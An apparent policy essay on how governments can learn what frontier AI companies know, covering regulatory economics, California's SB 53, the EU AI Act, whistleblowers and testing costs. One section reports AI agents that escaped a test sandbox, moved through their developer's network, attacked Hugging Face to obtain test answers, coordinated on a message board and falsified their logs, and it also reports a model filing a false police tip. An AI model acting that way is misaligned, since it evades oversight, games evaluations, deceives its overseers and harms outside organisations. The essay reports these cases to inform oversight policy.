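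Governments often can't pay companies at all. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, find conditions under which a regulator that can't pay does best simply to cap the price. Sometimes the best cap is so low that high-cost firms drop out, much as the government in the first example does best to offer 10 and lose the expensive tests. Baron and Myerson also assume that the regulator knows how likely each possible cost is, and nobody knows this for AI. Guo and Shmaya (2025) drop this assumption and look for a policy that works fairly well in all circumstances.

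### Checking afterwards

A regulator can also check what a firm tells it. In the 1984 article *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing*, the regulator audits a firm that reports high costs and orders a refund to consumers if the costs turn out to be lower.

Armstrong and Sappington show that even an imprecise check is powerful if the regulator can impose large enough penalties. In the safety test example, an adviser who is right only 60% of the time was worthless before, but penalties make the advice useful. The government now pays 40 to any company that claims a cost of 40. If the adviser later agrees with the company, the government adds a bonus of 60, and if the adviser disagrees, it imposes a fine of 90. For an honest company, the bonuses and fines cancel out on average. A company that lies pays the fine more often than it receives the bonus and loses 30 on average. That loss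 offsets what it gained by lying, so the government gets its full 25.

But honest companies pay the fine four times out of ten, which few courts would tolerate. With an adviser who is right 90% of the time, a fine of about 34 is enough, and one honest company in ten pays it. If the law allows only small fines, a company with low costs will still keep some rent. Expertise and legal power can therefore partly substitute for each other, but a government with little of either is in a weak negotiating position.

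### The right to decide and the power to decide

A government can have the formal right to decide and still leave the decision to the company. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The paper is mainly about bosses and subordinates.

In this theory, a boss and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, which all look the same until somebody studies them, and at least one would be a disaster. If the boss has studied the projects, she picks the one she likes best. If only the subordinate has, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because choosing blindly could be much worse. If the boss is informed 20% of the time and the subordinate 90% of the time, his favourite is chosen in 72% of cases, even though she could overrule him every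 time.

When a superior is overloaded or rushed, real authority shifts to the subordinate. A minister who has a week to decide on a model that took a company months to build is both overloaded and rushed. The veto that Bremmer and Suleyman wanted governments to keep has the same weakness.

But the boss is right to approve blindly only if the project the subordinate prefers won't harm her. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that if some projects would harm her, she can refuse to approve any project until the subordinate proves that his won't. A government could do the same by asking AI companies for a safety case before release, provided it can tell a good safety case from a poor one.

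A poorly informed government can also refuse, as the United States more or less did with Anthropic, but refusing is a crude way to steer a technology.

Formal authority over a company can also make it share less information. When a boss and a subordinate want sufficiently different things, the subordinate may withhold information because a well-informed boss would overrule him. Aghion and Tirole find that in this case a subordinate with independence shares more. A government that gains the power to block models may therefore hear less from companies than before, unless it also gains the power to demand answers.

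### Why interested advice stays vague

Officials who lack information often ask the company for it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a listener can learn from an informed speaker who can say anything without penalty and whose claims nobody can check.

Suppose an AI model's danger lies between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely, and only the company knows the actual level. The government wants rules exactly as strict as the danger requires, while the company wants them 10 points less strict.

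In this example, danger and strictness both run from 0 to 100, and the government wants strictness to equal the danger while the company wants it 10 points lower. The company cannot credibly report an exact danger. If the government believed the report, a company whose model has a danger of 60 would report 50. The government would learn to add 10, the company would start subtracting 20, and soon the reports would be uninformative. The company can credibly report only whether the danger is below or above 70. The government then sets strictness at 35 or 85, the middle of each range. A company at exactly 70 wants a strictness of 60, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the two reports. Every company below 70 prefers 35 and every company above 70 prefers 85, so they all have reason to report honestly.

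When the two sides want more similar things, Crawford and Sobel find, the advice can be more informative. If the company wanted rules only 2 points less strict, it could credibly distinguish five levels of danger. At a gap of 25 or more, its advice would be worthless. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum* to the paper, found mistakes in the original proof and repaired it. The theorem itself was correct.)

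In the example, "below 70" covers a wider range than "above 70", so a company's reassurance is vague and its warning is fairly precise. A government should therefore learn more from a company that admits a danger than from one that denies it. This assumes that companies always want weaker rules. A company that hopes strict rules will burden its smaller competitors might exaggerate the danger, and its warnings would then be vaguer than its reassurances.

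A company sometimes has reasons both to overstate and to understate what it reports. Armstrong and Sappington describe firms for which exaggerating one cost means understating another, so that in some cases they have no reason to lie. An AI company may face a similar problem if it tells regulators that its model is too weak to be dangerous and tells customers that the same model is the most capable on the market. Officials could compare what the company tells them with what it says in its advertising.

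### What silence tells a government

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with one that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can verify what they say. Even silence is informative under this approach. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), for example, a sensible buyer assumes that anything a salesman withholds about a product is unfavourable.

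Suppose every AI company has run the same safety test, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, where 100 is safest. If they all stay silent, the government assumes an average score of 50. Companies that scored above 50 will therefore publish. Now silence means a score below 50, or 25 on average, so companies above 25 publish as well. This continues until every company except the worst has a reason to publish. In theory, the government learns every company's score without a disclosure law.

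In practice the process often stalls, because it depends on the government knowing that a company has a result to hide. If half the companies never ran the test, a silent company may have no result to report, so companies that scored below about 41 can stay quiet and the government will treat them as if they had scored 41. A law requiring the test would remove this excuse.

Publishing may also harm the company, since a detailed result can help competitors or show attackers where a model is weak. The audience also has to notice that a result is missing, and an official who has never heard of a test will not wonder why the company didn't publish the score. General technical knowledge therefore helps officials find out even the facts that a company holds.

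### Copper in Chile

So far the government has been as ignorant at the end as at the beginning. In his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*, the economist Raymond Vernon considered what happens as a host country learns. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, explain his theory, which runs roughly like this:

1. A foreign company has money and skills that a poorer country needs to dig up its copper or oil. It could also invest elsewhere, so the country offers generous terms.
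2. The company builds the mine and can no longer take it away.
3. The mine turns out to be profitable, local people learn the business, and local firms appear that could replace the foreigners.
4. The government demands higher taxes or a larger share, and may eventually take the mine.

Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Chilean copper is the classic case. According to UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, Chile set up a Copper Department in 1955 to control and supervise the producers, and a 1966 law broadened its powers. In 1971 the government nationalised the mines of the American companies Anaconda and Kennecott.

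*Multinational Corporations and the Politics of Dependence* (Moran, 1975) describes how a country can decide to take control of an industry because it feels that outsiders decide its fate. But Moran's research on Chile also shows that companies can defend themselves. Eden and colleagues recount that Kennecott, which had built alliances at home and abroad, obtained nearly full compensation for its mines, while Anaconda had no allies in Chile and got nothing. By 1971 Chile may have understood both companies' mines equally well, in which case knowledge can't explain why only one company was paid.

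Vernon's pattern is much weaker outside mining and oil. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Bargaining power affected how much of a subsidiary the foreign parent owned, but the host countries did not steadily gain power. Where technology kept changing and firms were integrated across borders, the bargain became obsolete very slowly, and the companies' power could even grow. Vernon had also noticed that firms recovered their early advantage when an industry's technology became more demanding, as oil companies did to some extent when drilling moved into deep water.

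Mexico's experience with foreign car makers was the opposite of Chile's with copper. Eden and colleagues report that the government was strongest before the companies arrived, because they wanted to enter its market. Afterwards, the companies gained bargaining power as they built ties with local suppliers and kept promising new technology.

### Whether the bargain becomes obsolete in AI

AI companies look more like the car makers than the copper mines. A model's weights are a file, so a foreign government has little to seize, and a company can withdraw its service from a country without abandoning anything like a mine. Companies also keep releasing new models, so by the time officials understand one, they may be negotiating over the next, about which the company again knows much more than they do.

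Data centres are the exception because they are expensive and cannot move, so a host government can raise taxes or electricity prices once one is running. But a government that seized a data centre could get the chips without a frontier model, unlike one that seized a copper mine, which would get the copper too.

A large market still helps a government negotiate. A text on foreign investment from the Commonwealth of Nations says that "foot-loose" firms can play governments against one another, but that this matters less to a firm's choice where the market is attractive. This favours the European Union over, say, Denmark, and means that small countries would do better to negotiate together.

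Vernon's theory is about countries that host foreign companies, so it has little bearing on the United States, which didn't need years of learning to gain power over its own companies.

For other governments, the bargain probably becomes obsolete only for older models. Once anyone can download a model with a certain ability, no company can ask for much in exchange for access to that ability. A foreign government will keep falling behind on the facts about the newest models, but it won't have to rebuild its skills from scratch. Someone who has learned to design a good test or pick apart a safety case can use most of that experience on the next model, if the government can retain them.

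## What companies know that governments cannot see

An official who has learned to design a test or pick apart a safety case still needs facts that only the developer has. The ones that matter most are:

- which models the company has built but not released, since a government can't ask to test a model it has never heard of
- how the company uses its models internally
- how much computation went into training them, which several laws use to decide which models they cover
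- what the company's own tests showed
- what has gone wrong, and when the company noticed

Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release, is especially hard to see from outside. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model used only inside the company gets none of the attention that users, researchers and journalists give to a model on sale. It may also be riskier, because developers often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let a model read the company's code, change it and start training runs.

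Governments can see more of what companies do in other dangerous industries. Government inspectors work inside American nuclear plants and can read the monitoring data in real time. Drug companies have to send regulators their trial plans and results long before they can sell a drug.

### Knowing whom to ask, and about what

A regulator normally first establishes that an activity falls under the law, then demands information about it, judges whether the company complies and enforces the rules. Kwon and Casper argue that this order breaks down when a company deploys an AI model internally. To show that the model falls under the law, the regulator may need to know how much computation went into it, what it can do and how the company uses it. But the regulator cannot demand these facts until it has shown that the law applies.

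California's AI safety law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no current model meets this threshold, which it puts several orders of magnitude beyond current training runs. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites estimates that a few models had already passed it. Two well-known think tanks therefore disagreed about whether the law covered any model, and only the developers could have settled the matter.

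A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the same month has a worse version of the problem. It would let the US Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know which company to ask. It would bar developers that didn't cooperate from releasing their models, but that wouldn't deter a developer with no plans to release one. Kwon and Casper say such a company could run a very capable model for years without the government finding out, unless an employee spoke up.

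This circular problem is probably less serious than it sounds. Brookings counts only five to eight companies large enough to fall under SB 53's full duties, and a regulator doesn't need a register to identify a company like OpenAI. With a general power to ask questions, it could write to all of them. It would still have trouble knowing what to ask about, because a list of developers doesn't show which models each one is running. It could also miss a smaller company that crossed the threshold quietly.

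### What California and New York get to hear

SB 53 puts its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. They give other information to state officials in confidence.

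New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Its provisions on internal use are nearly identical to California's, but Kwon and Casper find some differences in the reporting:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Register of developers | None | Large developers file a statement and renew it every two years |
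| Risks from internal use | A summary every three months | A summary every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Incidents with imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees who work on critical safety risks | None |
| Independent check on the reports | None | None |

States learn about internal deployment mainly from the three-monthly summaries, which don't reveal much. A company assesses its own risks and sends in a summary without the test data or methods behind it. In California, it can also replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" of its own, according to the law quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

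The company also decides when it has changed a model enough to need a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that its developer assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March the model may be substantially different, although no single change was big enough to require a new disclosure. Both laws require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines "extensively".

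An official analysis by the California Assembly says that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for what companies disclose. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but someone must first detect the violation. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

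Other officials and the public see even less. Nobody can obtain the incident reports through a public records request, according to CalMatters (2025). The governor and legislators can receive them, possibly with parts blacked out. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is the most detailed study of how to put SB 53 into practice. It explains that the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy. The law relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and on government bodies to check their claims. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

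So far California has mostly trusted AI companies rather than checking what they do. More than a year after SB 53 passed, Ziosi and colleagues list basic choices still to be made about which companies the law should cover, how detailed their safety plans should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also say the state has to get better at evaluating models and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

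### A break-in below the threshold

The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was the first big test of these rules. For a hacking test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was a service that fetched software. They found an unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network and got online. According to OpenAI, they reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions.

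SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell California about the hack. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law requires companies to report only a short list of incidents, such as injuries, deaths and dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, and it leaves out what happens during an evaluation.

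Because of that exclusion, a law meant to generate evidence about AI risk missed what was probably the most important evidence of the year. There is a case for the exclusion, since testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and a state that wanted a report every time would soon have more than it could read. But these models had left the test and attacked another company.

California learned about the incident because OpenAI chose to publish it. OpenAI also let in investigators from two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. The investigators found that about 1,200 AI agents had discovered a shared message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs. But OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company acknowledged detecting irregular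 activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. A government can therefore learn a good deal from their report about what the models did, but very little about whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their systems had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either.

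Officials could learn little from other companies' silence. In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed such escapes. Officials had no way to tell whether Meta had a clean record or was hiding something. The companies that have still disclosed nothing may have better security, or they may not have looked for escapes.

A company may also take a long time to discover what its own model has done. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked it as spam, so it did little harm. Anthropic disclosed the case in October, along with other unintended actions on real websites. According to Fortune and The Business Times, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Stricter deadlines would speed up only the reporting.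 California's 15-day deadline, for example, starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly has more time after an incident to report it than one that monitors them closely.

California is now trying to learn more. In November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the safeguards that failed to prevent the attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, though usually slowly and only about the events in dispute. Two days after that report, the governor's office published *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which recommended broader incident reporting, mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and a power to order an emergency shutdown.

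These are only proposals. For now, California's auditing laws don't require any developer to have an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). New state laws ordinarily start the following January, so even a bill that passed easily could take effect several model generations late.

### What the European Union can demand

Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack but may not cover future incidents. OpenAI had told the EU AI Office about the attack.

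The AI Office can also ask for more than a company volunteers. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can serve many different uses. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes how it can escalate:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and reports on a model.
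2. If that isn't enough, or if the Act's scientific panel raises an alert, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give access, which can include the source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can tell a developer to comply or to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion. The Commission can also bargain. Before it evaluates a model or orders changes, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to deal with a serious risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. The AI Office will be better able to judge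 such an offer if it has read the developer's documents.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the riskiest models received additional questions. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered security, safety and copyright, but that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies.

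In September, a Commission spokesman took a harder tone, telling the AI companies to "get their house in order" and mentioning the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission would not comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU.

By October, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the summer's incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that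 new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission has some of the strongest legal powers over frontier AI in the world, but more than three months after getting them, it was still asking two companies how many incidents they had experienced.

The EU's powers are also weaker for models that a company only uses itself. Kwon and Casper say regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures for these models, because a developer must submit the detailed report on a model only when it places that model on the market. They think the Act probably does cover most internal models, since building a model into a working system for the developer's own use arguably counts as placing it on the market, but this reading is untested. The AI Office could demand the details, but it would need to know which model to ask about.

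Even complete answers from developers may be wrong. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes, three civil society groups and several researchers warn that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results, and urge the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

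### How much companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023, is a rough measure of what outsiders can learn without any legal power. The researchers score companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the wages it pays the people who prepare its data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, covers 13 companies. Seven submitted reports about their main model. The researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

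AI developers scored an average of 37 out of 100 for transparency in October 2023, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average rose to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in the index's latest edition. Foxxe Labs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* attributes the drop to leading developers withholding details such as the size of their datasets and the cost of training. IBM ranked first, and xAI and Midjourney ranked last, according to aicatnews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

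The drop from 58 to 40 overstates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that the researchers added new indicators and made several old ones harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which would lower the average even if the other companies' scores had not changed. The low average is better evidence than the decline, because it means that companies on average failed to satisfy 60 of 100 indicators that the researchers thought reasonable.

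The Index also measures what companies disclose publicly, and a government may know more. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* observes that companies increasingly disclose information privately, under both voluntary commitments and recent laws. That could leave governments better informed while the public learns less. Fewer outsiders would then be able to tell an official that a company's report is wrong.

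Some governments learn more by testing models with the companies' consent, but a company that consents can also choose what to hand over.

### Employees who talk

When a regulator can't see inside a company, employees may be its only reliable source. SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for concerns and to give the employee who raised one monthly updates on the investigation. But its protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds something alarming may have no protection under the law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this narrow wording to late amendments. The EU AI Office has opened its own whistleblower tool, which at least lets employees bypass the company.

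In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

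The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a rule about sensitive information while doing something useful for safety. Without seeing the messages and the rules, outsiders can't judge how serious the breach was or whether OpenAI would have overlooked it in a less awkward case. But METR is one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and governments learned much of what they know about it from METR's work. If employees become afraid to talk even to investigators their own company invited in, governments will learn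 less, whoever was right about these dismissals.

### Why companies keep secrets

Companies have good reasons for not telling governments everything. Kwon and Casper accept that a developer's methods for building and testing its models are legitimate trade secrets that were expensive to develop. If the developer shares these details with a government, they could leak to competitors, hackers could steal them, or officials might have to release them under a transparency law. An unreleased model may be more valuable than anything on the market, and foreign spies are likely to want it.

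These are good reasons not to publish the details, but weaker reasons to withhold them from a regulator that can protect them. Banking, nuclear and drug regulators routinely handle commercial secrets. To do the same, an AI regulator would need secure premises, strict rules and staff who can understand the material. A developer may be acting responsibly if it refuses to send its model's weights to an agency that lacks these, but it would have less excuse for refusing to let an inspector read test results at the developer's offices.

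A company's security may not be very good either. Kwon and Casper point out that strong protection is expensive and slows development, so developers racing one another have a reason to skimp on it.

Companies also have a less respectable reason to withhold information, because disclosure gets them into trouble. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack and then faced a lawsuit from California and questions from the EU. OpenAI may well deserve both, but a competitor with a similar incident in its logs could decide to keep quiet.

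Requiring every developer to report incidents would weaken this incentive, because honest companies would no longer be the only ones to suffer for their incidents. That may be part of why OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). The requirement would work only if the penalty for hiding an incident were worse than the consequences of reporting it, and if the state had a decent chance of finding out. A $1 million fine is unlikely to deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

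## Money, staff and computing power on each side

A government is more likely to catch a company hiding an incident if its staff know where to look and it can pay for the tests they want to run. The US testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The US centre had no permanent director in November 2026.

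The government hired a director for the centre in April and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Since then, the head of NIST, which houses the centre, has also served as its acting director.

It is also unclear who runs the centre. It belongs to the Commerce Department, but the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, the director of science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, because coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly. By November the centre's officials had been asked to report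 informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings to please the industry. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent to Kratsios and Cairncross in June, concerns reports that the centre had orders to stop publishing its test findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both sides may be right. The centre's results now reach decision-makers more directly, which would ease Whittlestone and Clark's worry, but a company that dislikes a result also has fewer people to persuade.

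### What the US centre would need

The think tank IFP estimated that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asks of it. IFP worked out how many people each task would need and compared the result with similar organisations. A limited version of the centre, which could run basic tests on new models but do little else, would cost $26 million.

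Several other figures are in circulation, and they measure different things:

| Amount per year | What it is |
|---|---|
| $10 million | What Congress gave the centre for 2026, the same as in each of the two years before |
| $15 million | The same sum plus half of a $10 million loan spread over two years |
| $20 million | What a bill now before Congress would provide |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a limited centre |
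| $27 million | What the president requested for 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a fully equipped centre |
| About $89 million | The UK institute's £66 million at October 2026 exchange rates |
| $850 million | What the US would spend if it gave testing the same share of its government budget as the UK does |

The bill's sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks the right figure is close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it because he couldn't yet know exactly how much the centre would need. The senior Democrat on the committee said she would have supported the amendment. Kratsios told the committee that the centre could use more resources.

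IFP's $84 million covers a lot of work besides checking models, such as promoting American standards abroad. About $38 million of it is for designing and running tests, writing standards and monitoring the field, not counting support staff and computing. A government that only wanted to check companies' claims could probably manage with less than $84 million, but not with $10 million. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so the centre's present budget would pay for fewer than 30 and leave nothing for computers.

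### How Britain hired a hundred specialists

The UK's AI Security Institute had about 200 staff in June 2026, more than 100 of them technical, according to its job advert *Director AISI*. Its *About* web page also lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing, but that figure is the value of national supercomputing programmes, not money the institute can spend.

In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money is part of the package described in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). How much it adds to the yearly budget depends on how many years it covers.

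Britain decided early to recruit from industry. Jade Leung, who used to lead OpenAI's governance team, became chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and then, in September 2026, its vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. It also adds a "technical talent allowance" to the civil service salary and gives researchers access to several frontier models before their release.

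The British institute offers most technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, and it advertised its director's job at £100,000 to £162,500. At October's exchange rate, £145,000 is about $195,000, almost exactly the top of the standard American civil service scale. Kratsios told Congress that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, which is surely true, but it is also true in London. Britain still hired a hundred of them by funding that many salaries and offering interesting work, so salary caps can't be the main reason the American centre is small.

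Britain also has trouble keeping people. The AI Security Institute's recruitment page now describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. But the institute has filled its top jobs, and two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* in late November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Schaake admitted that the EU AI Office has struggled to hire.

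### Why company budgets are a poor yardstick

The companies have far more money. Judging by its maximum fine under the EU's AI Act, Alphabet has a yearly turnover of more than €300 billion, several thousand times the UK institute's budget.

This comparison is not very informative, because much of Alphabet's turnover has nothing to do with frontier models. Even a figure for AI alone would mislead, because checking a model costs far less than building it. A government can find out whether a model can break into a computer network without matching the company's thousands of engineers or its data centres. It needs some testers as good as the company's own, which is why salaries matter, and enough computing power to run the tests properly.

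### What a test costs

Running a single test can be cheap enough for even the US centre to afford. Companies charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. In hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a model could use up to 50 million tokens on each attempt. The institute reported that the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a public leaderboard that spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models, or less than $2 per attempt.

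These prices don't hold for harder tasks. In the institute's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If going from 10 million to 20 million tokens adds five points, the next five take another 20 million tokens and the five after that take another 40 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate* reports that token use grows with the time a human expert would need for the same task, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task and billions for a task that takes a week.

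If an attempt that uses all 50 million tokens costs $60, one that uses a billion would cost $1,200 at the same price per token. A thousand such attempts would cost $1.2 million, or 12% of the US centre's yearly budget. Models can now do work that takes a skilled person days, so a government most needs to test them on these long tasks.

A tester who stops too early will think that a model is less capable than it is. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that tests with a fixed budget can understate what models can do in several fields, and it warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). More computing doesn't always help. On a set of medical questions, every model reached its best score within the standard budget. Extra computing helps most where a model can check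 its own work, as in hacking, where it can run a piece of code to see whether it breaks in.

If a company has run the long version of a test and the government only the short one, the government may underestimate the danger and accept weak safeguards. In its estimate, IFP budgets computing at only 8% of staff and overhead costs, or roughly $6 million a year for the fully equipped centre. That may be too little if tasks keep getting longer, although falling prices per token would help.

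### The "tokenocracy"

Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, thinks the price of tokens already determines who can hold the laboratories to account. In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), he describes a "tokenocracy" in which only people with tokens and computer chips can do the necessary research. His example is the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research worked on it unpaid, running OpenAI's models with $400,000 in credits from the company.

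Frazier is probably right about universities and small charities. Few of them could spend $400,000 on a single investigation, and those that accept the company's credits depend on its goodwill for the next one. The argument is weaker for governments, because $400,000 is 4% of the US centre's small budget and well under 1% of the UK institute's. A government therefore has little financial reason to rely on donated tokens.

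More tokens also can't make up for a lack of access. The investigators lacked some of the relevant files, and Frazier says they left open how far the attack had reached into OpenAI's own systems. Ten times the credits would not have settled that without the files. A government also can't buy time on a model that its developer won't let outsiders use.

### Small countries and China

Testing a model costs a government about the same whether it has 5.8 million citizens or 340 million. IFP's limited centre would cost less than 10 cents per American but about $4.50 per Dane. Denmark's technology ambassador had a team of about 11, which is enough to talk to companies but not to test their models. A small country would do better to share the expense with others. This already happens to some extent, since the UK institute has published Inspect, its testing software, which researchers around the world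 use for free.

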